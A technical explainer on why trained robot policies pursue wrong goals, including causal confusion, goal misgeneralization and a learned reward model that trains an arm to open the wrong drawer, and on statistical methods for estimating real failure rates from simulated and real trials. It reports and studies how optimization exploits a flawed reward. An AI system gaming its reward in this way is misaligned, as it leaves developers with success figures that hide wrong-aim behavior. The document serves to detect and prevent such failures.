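### Copying a cue that came with the action

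de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a cloned driving policy whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light goes with braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives, nobody else presses the brake, the light stays off, and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. With the dashboard masked, the same network learns to react to the pedestrian. *Causal confusion* is this reliance on something that accompanied the expert's action instead of on what caused it.

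Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the light also comes on with braking there. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment that compared two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one of which also received the car's recent path. That policy predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. The recent path helps with prediction because drivers usually continue what they were just doing. But when the policy with the recent path drove, it needed an average of 2.94 interventions, against 1.30 for the other.

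You can tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it by changing one without the other. If the dashboard brake light comes on for no reason, a human driver keeps going. de Haan and colleagues train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset either by asking the expert about states where policies using different subsets disagree most, or by running the candidate policies and comparing their rewards. They tested this on simulated control tasks and Atari games, with demonstrations generated by software.

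Causal confusion doesn't always produce a wrong-aim failure. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the "inertia problem," in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A delivery robot with this fault would stop for a pedestrian and never start again, and an observer would record it as stuck. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. If someone moves the bowl, the robot's hand could close on air, which would look like poor grasping.

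### Pursuing a goal that used to coincide with the right one

A policy that learns by trial and error can similarly learn the wrong goal, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the character still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

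Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in a maze game, the policy had learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese always was. It stopped relying on the corner only when the cheese was moved around within a quite large region near it. So developers can't rely on a standard share of exceptions in the training data to prevent the problem.

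Domain randomization maximizes average reward, so rare situations count for little. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimizes the worst expected regret, the largest shortfall from what the best policy could have achieved in the same situation. Under this objective, a level with the coin in an unusual place matters a great deal, however rare it is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximizes the average but not when it approximately minimizes the worst regret. In its grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for.

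### Wrong aims on physical robots

The experiments with the coin and the brake-light type of error took place in simulation. The physical evidence comes from arms that follow written instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the π0.5 model on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical white cups, the familiar task used the middle cup. When told to use the left or right cup instead, the arm touched the correct one in only 20 and 30 percent of trials. In another scene, it failed to handle a cube absent from the fine-tuning data in 5 of 10 trials, and in 4 of those failures it reverted to familiar behavior.

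Fang and colleagues use a simple method to distinguish aim from skill: they count separately whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether it finished the task. However, their demonstrations came from the real robot, so the experiment doesn't show that a wrong aim can carry over from a simulator to a real robot.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, sorted 381 simulated runs of π0.5 after changing the instruction or the scene. In 69 percent, the arm carried out a familiar task or a mixture of familiar ones. In 27 percent it did what the change required, at least roughly, and in only 4 percent did its movement become incoherent. In nine runs they both swapped two objects and shifted them. Each time, the arm adjusted its path to the new position but followed the object that now stood where the target used to be, so the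 policy was using its camera competently to reach the wrong object.

Success on a real arm also depended on whether the demonstrations required the policy to use visual input. With 400 demonstrations in a single layout, the arm succeeded in all 40 trials in that layout but only 3 of 40 with the object in new positions. Chen and colleagues then spread 400 demonstrations over four layouts, where the same instruction required different reaches, and trained on matched pairs of these demonstrations. Success in new positions rose to 35 of 40 trials.

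Two more useful probes are removing the target object and replacing the instruction with random letters. Both take a minute on a real robot. In the simulated tests of *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing still reached for the usual spot when the bottle was gone. When the bottle was back but the instruction was a string of random letters, the policy still put the dressing in the basket.

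### A wrong aim that survived transfer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a wrong aim learned in simulation persists on a real robot. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. A run succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimeters open. A failed run counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer moved more than 20 millimeters further out.

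The initial policy came from supervised learning, ending with 167 "physically validated" drawer demonstrations. The paper doesn't say whether people or scripts produced them, so the experiment can't show whether a demonstrator's intent was preserved. It tests the intent stated in the instruction, "open the middle drawer."

Luo and colleagues then trained the policy further in simulation, using Robometer as the reward, which was a sensible choice. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe training the model on more than a million recordings of robots and people, including failures. They also paired recordings with the wrong instruction and taught the model to give those pairs no credit. In their test on a real arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 percent. They had warned, too, that RoboReward often gave top scores for picking up the wrong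 object.

Over five training runs, training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same (+1.6, within the margin of error). RoboReward had the same fault, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

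Luo and colleagues then tested the initial policy and three trained policies per reward on a real arm with a full-scale copy of the cabinet, without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 real trials. The simulated figures are averages for the same policies, and all figures are percentages.

| Policy | Success, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, real |
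|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 17.2 | 10.8 | 14.1 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 26.8 | 17.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Trained on true completion | 31.3 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 10.0 |

On the real arm, success fell by about a third in every row, partly because the real test required 60 millimeters instead of 54. The wrong-drawer rate of the Robometer policies hardly fell. With 120 trials, that contrast could be partly chance, but the 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer rate between the two rewards is better established, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25 points. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each policy trained on true completion.

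The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than they succeeded. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise from 10.8 to 17.5 percent and concluded that the training had worked. The reality gap didn't cause the fault, since the same policies opened the wrong drawer in simulation, where a developer could have found the problem by counting those errors.

### Why success and wrong-drawer failures rose together

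Training of this kind raises the reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the new policy close to the initial one, π₀. In the ideal case, the new policy gives each possible run τ a probability of

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Each run's new probability is its old probability times the exponential of its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this formula to the initial policy's runs, with β set to 0.5 and each run given Robometer's average score for its outcome.

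| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes, but both became more common because both scored far above the fumbles that made up most of the initial runs. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average of the runs it is compared with. Using the individual scores, Luo and colleagues' formula gives increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-drawer failures, while eight training runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2. The formula only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviors occur, but actual training also creates new ones.

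Strong optimization can make the problem easier to notice. In a more restricted setup, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 in one Robometer run, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

Which kinds of runs replace each other depends on the task. In a second simulated task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a stack of the wrong cube took the place of a stack of the right one. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase only when the decoy was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero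 in the two others.

### Why the reward looked accurate

Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.85 on the initial policy's runs, which most developers would accept. But this figure is an average over two kinds of failure:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(success, wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(success, other failure)

Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. There were 72 among 424 failures, so λ is 0.17, and

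0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

Robometer was good at telling successes from fumbles, and hardly better than a coin toss at telling the right drawer from the wrong one.

Luo and colleagues also scored the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup," average scores fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer," runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while wrong-drawer failures, in which the upper drawer had moved, averaged only 0.60. Robometer could evidently detect that a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. Luo and colleagues recommend training such models on more examples of the same action applied to a neighboring object.

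More data of the usual kind may not help. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), researchers found causal confusion in rewards learned from human preferences on three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

Luo and colleagues also cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the general point that a reward with low prediction error can still lead to high regret after optimization. For example, a reward that mis-scores one run in a thousand has a tiny average error, but training can make that kind of run common. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between reward accuracy and policy success. Success rose in the drawer experiment too, and a correlation with success doesn't show what happens in the runs that fail.

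### A check before training, and a repair

Luo and colleagues turn the formula into a check that needs only the initial policy:

1. Run the initial policy once on a fixed set of test situations.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward that will be used for training.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the runs they compete with. In the drawer task these are all runs, and in the stacking task they are the correct stacks. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

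The check takes 120 to 512 runs, while a single training run takes 5,040, and a person can do the labeling from video. Its prediction was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them it was made before training.

It also works on real recordings. In the initial policy's 120 real trials, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes, and 0.10 across all trials. In simulation, successes had scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, so the reversal looks like reward drift, although the comparison on real trials rests on 13 successes and 10 wrong-drawer failures.

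The fix removes the credit a run earns for moving the wrong object. After each simulated run, the software returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position and renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. Runs that opened the upper drawer now show it in its original position and score 0.19 on average instead of 0.61. Policies trained on this reward did about as well in simulation as those trained on true completion. On the real arm, they succeeded in 18.3 percent of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent.

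Simply giving no reward when another object moves doesn't work. Of the initial policy's 88 simulated successes, 85 nudged another drawer by more than a millimeter, and training with this rule reduced successes to 25.

Re-rendering needs the simulator's record of where everything is, so it can repair training in simulation but not directly on a real robot. It can also hide violations of unstated constraints. If the arm knocks over a vase while opening the right drawer, the software stands the vase up again before scoring, so the policy isn't penalized. A developer who uses re-rendering needs a separate penalty for such damage.

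The evidence covers two simulated tasks. Luo and colleagues tried only one of them on hardware, using a cabinet built to match the simulation. In the main hardware study, even the policies trained on true completion succeeded in only 20 percent of trials. The size of the effect may be quite different for a better robot, because a policy that rarely fumbles has fewer low-scoring runs that training could turn into wrong-drawer runs.

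### Labeling hardware trials

The hardware study's three outcomes can hide unwanted side effects in successful attempts. Over eight simulated training runs with Robometer, success rose by 10.0 points, but in about half of that increase (5.1 points) the arm also opened the upper drawer. Those successes aren't good ones if people want the other drawers left alone. The delivery robot that brushes past people on its way to the right door belongs in the same group. It was described earlier as a wrong-aim failure, but it is better counted separately from a robot that goes to the wrong door.

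| Label | What happened | Drawer robot | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Intended result, within every written limit | Opens only the middle drawer | Reaches the door and keeps its distance |
| Skill failure | Tried for the intended result and fell short | Hand slips off the middle handle | Gets stuck at a curb |
| Wrong-aim failure | Went for something else | Pulls the upper drawer | Stops at the neighbor's door |
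| Breach of an unstated constraint | Intended result, but outside a limit | Opens both drawers | Passes people at 30 centimeters |

A failed trial can also break a limit, so the form should have a separate box for breaches, which the observer fills in for every trial. The observer should also record whether the situation tested the limit.

The observer should judge whether the robot lost skill or changed its aim by what it tried to do, even if it then fumbled. In the drawer study, an arm that grasped the wrong drawer's handle (the upper one) but failed to pull it open counted as an ordinary failure, so the wrong-drawer figures may understate how often the aim was wrong. If nobody can tell what the robot was trying to do, "unclear" is a better entry than "skill failure."

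The developer should set the thresholds before the first trial and check afterwards that the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Luo and colleagues repeated their simulated comparison with limits from 5 to 50 millimeters for the upper drawer, and the difference between the rewards remained. They also ran the main hardware policies in random order within each round, so that a change in the lighting or the robot would affect them equally. A second person should label part of the recordings without seeing the first person's answers. When Chen and colleagues did this for 117 runs, agreement on whether the robot had followed a familiar behavior was 0.78 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

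Labeling a failure as a wrong aim does not identify its cause. To narrow it down, the developer can recreate the same starting positions in the simulator and run the policy there. If the policy opens the upper drawer there too, the likely cause is the demonstrations or the reward. If it does so only on the real cabinet, the developer should first compare the camera images and commands from the simulator with those from the real robot.

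## Estimating real failure rates from simulated and real trials

In the drawer study, the simulator predicted the Robometer policies' wrong-drawer rate well but overestimated their success rate by about half, which the researchers learned only by running real trials. A developer can run a million simulated trials but perhaps only fifty real ones, so it matters how much the simulated trials can improve a failure-rate estimate based on the real ones.

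### Whether the simulator ranks policies correctly

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room to make a simulated replica. They then ran nine navigation policies through the same 405 episodes in the replica and on a real wheeled robot. This gave each policy i a simulated score sᵢ and a real score rᵢ. Their sim-to-real correlation coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two:

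SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here s̄ and r̄ are averages over the policies. A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and a value near 0 means a better simulated score does not predict a better real one.

With the simulator settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation coefficient between simulated and real success was 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the policies had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped on contact. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, the coefficient rose to 0.844. They had picked the best of 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise using the same nine policies and the same room, so the figure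 is probably too optimistic for a new policy or another building. When Gervet and colleagues tested robots searching homes, the ranking of policy variants even appeared to reverse between simulation and reality.

Matching the simulator to the real setup mattered just as much for policies trained on real demonstrations. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between real results and results on a general simulated benchmark, and 0.895 when the simulated tasks copied the real ones.

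Correlation has a weakness when policies perform about equally well, because small chance differences can then change it a lot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore weight each ranking mistake by its real cost. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation V(i, j) is the difference between their real success rates, and otherwise it is zero. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, averages each policy's worst case:

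MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Suppose three policies succeed on real robots 80, 50 and 45 percent of the time. A simulator that swaps the last two in its ranking has an MMRV of (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. One that swaps the first two has an MMRV of 0.20. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the orderings, is 0.5 in both cases, though the second mistake would lead a developer to choose the 50 percent policy over the 80 percent one.

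Li and colleagues used these measures to test SIMPLER, which simulates two common robot-arm setups. The policies had learned from real data and were then tested in simulation, the reverse of the usual direction, but the measures work the same way. Over three kinds of task, SIMPLER averaged an MMRV of 0.056 and a Pearson correlation of 0.924. Ranking the policies by their prediction error on held-out demonstrations did much worse, with an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308.

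SIMPLER matched real results less closely with newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real arm, using five recent policies and nine tabletop tasks. The average Spearman correlation with the real results was 0.400 for SIMPLER and 0.700 for REALM, a more realistic simulator. Briefly training the policies on REALM's data raised its correlation to 0.875. The real rankings are noisy because each policy was run only five times per task and type of change. With only five policies, a random ordering reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the policies change substantially, using as many policies as possible.

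### Why a good ranking can go with a wrong rate

Suppose a simulator halves every failure rate, so policies that fail 2, 4 and 8 percent of the time on real robots fail 1, 2 and 4 percent of the time in simulation. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet someone who relied on the simulated rates would expect half as many failures as happen on real robots. Neither measure detects an error that consistently raises or lowers all the scores.

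In SIMPLER's own tests on drawer tasks, for example, Li and colleagues tried seven combinations of realistic backgrounds and textures. Five had the same ranking error (an MMRV of 0.087), but their average gap between real and simulated success ranged from 19.8 to 32.8 percentage points. Even the best of the seven had a gap of 13.6 points. The researchers say they want to predict relative performance, not reproduce real behavior one to one, which is enough for choosing between two versions of a policy.

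Simulated and real robots can also succeed equally often but fail in different ways. For example, both might succeed in 70 percent of trials, but the simulated robot fumbles in 28 percent and goes for the wrong object in 2 percent, while the real one fumbles in 10 percent and goes for the wrong object in 20 percent. A simple measure of overlap adds the smaller of the two shares for each outcome, which here gives 70 + 10 + 2, or 82 percent. The overlap for the Robometer policies in the drawer study is 89 percent, and most of the mismatch arises because the real robot fumbled more often and succeeded less often than the simulated one.

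A developer can also check whether the same changes hurt performance in simulation and on real robots. In the 2026 comparison of simulators, unfamiliar objects hurt policies on real robots most, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this order. In another simulator, VLA-Arena, new layouts appeared most harmful, so a developer using it might have collected more demonstrations of the wrong kind.

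### Learned video simulators

Several groups now evaluate policies inside *video world models*, networks that predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy acts on the predicted image, the model predicts the next one, and a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded. Nobody has to build the scene by hand. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes the correlation between success in the world model and success on the real robot as a key measure of the model's quality, and for some models this correlation is very high.

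*ProWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.95 over three policies and four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six policies, each run through the same 90 sessions. Its model received the policy's action sequence along with the first image, so the model's prediction errors could not affect the policy's actions. *PlayWorld* (2026), which learned from robots' undirected play, reports a lower correlation of 0.877, but its predicted mix of failure types broadly matched the real one.

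For comparison, *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a conventional physics simulator, reached a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real picking tasks. There were too few real trials of opening and closing things to be as certain about those tasks.

Video models typically err by showing failed attempts succeeding. For example, a gripper closes just beside a cup, and in the next predicted frame the cup is in the gripper. *DreamTrue* (2026) found this in its baseline model and reduced the average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although it compared the predictions with a physics simulator, not with real trials. The remaining errors nearly cancelled out over all 24 test conditions, leaving an average bias of only 0.4 points, so the overall average hid errors of about 7 points in individual conditions. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two models both made the tasks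 look easier than they were, even though one ranked the policies better than the other.

Video models refine each prediction over several steps, and using fewer steps to save computation can also change how they rank policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that with only two steps, some models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real result.

The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but still help rank policies. The direction of the error also matters for safety, because a model that turns missed grasps into successful ones will underestimate failures. *ProWorld* adds simulated failures to its training data for this reason.

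### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

A biased simulator can still help to estimate a real rate if the developer measures the bias. Let Y be the real result in a randomly chosen situation, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let f be the simulated result in the same situation. The average real result is then

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

This is true however bad the simulator is. The first term needs only simulated trials, so the developer can estimate it very accurately. The second needs paired trials, in which the real robot and the simulated one face the same situation. With N extra simulations and n pairs, the estimate is

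(average of f over the N simulations) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply it to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and call their method SureSim.

Suppose a developer runs 50 pairs. The real robot succeeds in 35 (70 percent) and the simulated one in 40 (80 percent). In 1,000 further simulations, the robot succeeds 78 percent of the time. The estimate is

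0.78 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.68

The precision depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree. The squared standard error is

SE² = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

If 7 pairs disagree, with 1 success only on the real robot and 6 only in simulation, the average squared difference is 7/50 and the average difference is −0.1. The variance of the difference is then 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13, so

SE = √(0.78 × 0.22/1000 + 0.13/50) = 0.053

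The 50 real trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065. The table compares this with a case in which 21 pairs disagree. The success rates, and therefore the estimate of 68 percent, are the same in both cases.

| | 7 pairs disagree | 21 pairs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 34 | 27 |
| Only the real robot succeeds | 1 | 8 |
| Only the simulated robot succeeds | 6 | 13 |
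| Both fail | 9 | 2 |
| Standard error, combined estimate | 0.053 | 0.091 |
| Standard error, real trials alone | 0.065 | 0.065 |

In the first case, the developer would have needed about 76 real trials to reach the same precision without the simulator. In the second case, the combined estimate is worse than one based on the real trials alone. With these success rates, the simulator improves the estimate if 9 or fewer of the 50 pairs disagree and worsens it if 11 or more do.

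The relevant correlation is between simulated and real results in individual situations for a single policy. In the example, it is about 0.65 in the first case and −0.11 in the second. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still be useless for estimating a policy's real failure rate, because it may not reproduce which situations the policy fails in.

The method also works for each type of failure. To estimate the wrong-aim rate, the developer sets Y and f to 1 for a wrong-aim failure and 0 for anything else. Separate estimates are useful because a comparison of successes would count a pair of trials as agreeing when the simulated arm fumbles and the real one opens the wrong drawer, since both failed.

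### What the correction saved on real robots

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations and was then tested on the other objects. With 60 paired evaluations and 700 extra simulations, the width of the 90 percent confidence interval for its average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimated that this reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25 percent, so real trials alone would have needed about 80 evaluations to match the 60 pairs. For a version of the π0 model trained on seven objects, the reduction was over 20 percent.

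The simulator didn't help when the researchers started π0 only from its three easier positions. The average scores were close, at 0.983 on the real arm and 0.932 in simulation, but the correlation between paired results was −0.05. The differences within pairs varied twice as much as the real scores did, so running more simulations couldn't have helped. A policy that nearly always succeeds leaves few failures for a simulator to predict, and a developer who is about to release a robot will probably have such a policy.

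To make paired real and simulated trials agree more often, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the real and simulated policy, and replaced each single simulated run with the average of 20 runs from starting points within a 2-centimeter square. Averaging helps because a tiny difference in position can decide whether a single grasp succeeds.

The guarantee requires the pairs and the extra simulations to come from the same range of situations. SureSim took its extra objects from an online collection of 3D models, filtered to resemble the real ones. In one π0 experiment, simulated scores averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. If the extra objects were simply harder, this difference of about 5 points shifts the estimate by the same amount. A developer should draw all the situations first, choose the pairs from them at random, and fix the simulator's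 settings before seeing the paired results.

Small tests can make combining simulated and real trials look better than it is. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two policies grasp a letter-shaped object. For each policy, they compared three estimates, each from 20 pairs of simulated and real trials, with the result of 300 real trials. For the policy π0.5, the real trials in the pairs gave 75, 55 and 75 percent, the combined estimates were 70, 66 and 71, and the 300 trials gave 65. The close agreement between the combined estimates may be luck. The simulated and real results disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, which implies a standard error of about 12.5 points for a combined estimate from 20 pairs, against 10.4 from the real trials alone. The second policy's pairs also imply a slight loss of precision.

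### Betting on the next real trial

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators to decide how much each real trial should count. Before each trial, a collection of simulators predicts whether the real score will be above or below the current estimate. The software places a bet bₜ between 0 and 1, which is larger when the predicted difference is large and the predicted scores vary little. After the real score yₜ comes in, simulators that predicted well get more say in the next bet. The final estimate is a weighted average of the real scores:

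estimate = Σ bₜyₜ / Σ bₜ

For example, if two trials score 1 and 0 with bets of 0.2 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.2, while a plain average would be 0.5.

The paper proves that this weighted average has a lower expected squared error than a plain average exactly when the weights reduce variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. SureSim removes the simulator's bias, whereas betting accepts some bias to reduce variance. If all the trials are equally noisy, unequal weights can't reduce the variance term in the theorem, so any gain depends on the bets favoring less noisy trials. The ideal bets also require knowing the true average, which the developer is trying to find, so in practice the method approximates them.

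Mahboob and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that had learned from demonstrations to move a bucket by 102 millimeters. They used 119 trials as a reference and estimated the placement error from runs of 30 trials. Most collections of simulators gave better estimates than plain averaging, especially later in a run, but a deliberately skewed collection did not help. The simulators were invented probability distributions that did not model the arm, and the runs overlapped heavily.

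The method checks whether the bets contain any information. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and gains or loses according to the bets. If the bets had no advantage, the chance of finishing with 20 or more would be at most 5 percent. But this check doesn't give a confidence interval for the failure rate, so a developer who needs an upper limit on harm would do better with SureSim's intervals or real trials alone.

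### Harm too rare to observe

Neither method handles failures that never occur in the real trials. If 50 pairs all agree, the variance of their differences is zero and the standard error formula gives almost zero, which is clearly too small.

The right calculation starts from the chance of seeing no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

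p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. That limit is about 6 percent after 50 trials and 0.3 percent after 1,000. To show with the same confidence that a delivery robot injures someone on at most one trip in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 trips without an injury, all with the same software and in conditions like those the robot will meet.

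Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, testers would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

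It is tempting to drive those miles in a simulator. A real failure, however, can happen in two ways: the simulated robot fails in the same situation too, or it doesn't. The second case is a disagreement, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + disagreement rate

If the policy doesn't fail in simulation, running more simulations can make the limit on the simulated failure rate as small as the developer likes, but only paired simulated and real trials can limit the disagreement rate. By the rule of three, if 1,000 pairs show no disagreements, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. The limit on the real failure rate is the sum of these two limits, so it stays at about 0.3 percent or higher however many simulations succeed. If none of the 1,000 real trials failed, they would give the same limit on their own, so the simulations don't lower it.

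The simulator is more useful for common failures than for rare ones. Suppose that both robots fail in the same 20 of the 1,000 pairs and that millions of simulations put the simulated rate at 2.0 percent. The real rate is then at most about 2.3 percent, while the real trials alone would only show that it is at most about 2.9 percent. A developer can therefore measure events that come before harm and happen often enough to count, such as passing within 30 centimeters of someone. The count doesn't show how many of those close passes lead to an injury.

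### Finding rare failures faster

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more frequent in the tests and then corrects for it. Let p(x) be how often situation x normally occurs and q(x) how often it occurs in the tests. Each result ψ(x), which is 1 for a failure, gets a weight of p(x)/q(x):

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose a child steps in front of the delivery robot on one trip in 10,000, and the simulated robot hits the child in 10 percent of those cases, so the true simulated rate is one collision in 100,000 trips. A million ordinary simulations would produce about 10 collisions. If the developer instead has a child step out in half of the simulations, 1,000 runs produce about 50 collisions, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again one in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to give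 an equally precise estimate.

This saves a great deal of computing, but it gives a more precise estimate of the simulated rate, not the real one. If the real robot's brakes are weaker and it hits the child in 40 percent of cases, the estimate is four times too low. If children step out on one trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. Badithela and colleagues make the second point about self-driving cars, where the difficulty of modeling real conditions can bias the guarantees. The method also can't correct for situations the simulator never produces, such as pedestrians on the curb side in the earlier example.

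*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures directly. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A search program, often trained by reinforcement learning, controls disturbances such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's steps. The program gets a bonus for causing a failure and a penalty for unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable way to make the robot fail. This method can find failures in a few thousand runs that random testing might miss in millions.

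The search produces a list of failures and how they happened, but not a failure rate. The simulator's probabilities guide the search, and some of the failures it finds may depend on errors in the simulator's physics. If the search finds nothing, the policy could still fail in a way that the simulator can't reproduce. A developer can replay the simulated failures on the real robot, with a mannequin in place of the pedestrian, but those replays shouldn't go into the paired estimate because they are not a random sample of situations.

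Importance sampling also works with real trials. According to Mahboob and colleagues, robotics researchers typically use the simulator to choose which real tests to run more often. If the real robot stops in all of 300 staged encounters with a child-sized mannequin, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 percent on the collision rate per encounter. If such an encounter occurs once in 10,000 trips, the limit is one collision per million trips. Showing this with ordinary trips would take three million of them without a collision. The staged encounters test the real brakes and cameras, but the limit covers only this hazard. It also depends on the mannequin moving as children do and on someone having counted how often children step out.

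## Moving to hardware in stages and limiting harm

Paired trials and staged encounters miss some failures, especially rare ones. Developers therefore hand control of real hardware to a policy gradually, so that a fault does little damage when it first appears.

### Steps between the simulator and the public

The order below is common, although projects merge or skip steps. The criteria are suggestions for a delivery robot, and the developer should set the exact limits before each step begins.

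| Step | What it can reveal | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| A second simulator | Reliance on one simulator's physics or images | Success and the written constraints hold up in both |
| Real electronics with simulated sensors | Delays, lost messages, a computer that is too slow | Commands arrive on time for hours, even after staged faults |
| Policy runs without authority beside a human operator | Odd commands in response to real sensor data | Someone has explained every large disagreement with the operator |
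| Restrained or low-speed trials | Real braking, grip and contact | No unexplained breach of a constraint at the current speed |
| Supervised operation | Situations that nobody staged | Takeovers are rarer than a set limit, and none was for a wrong aim |
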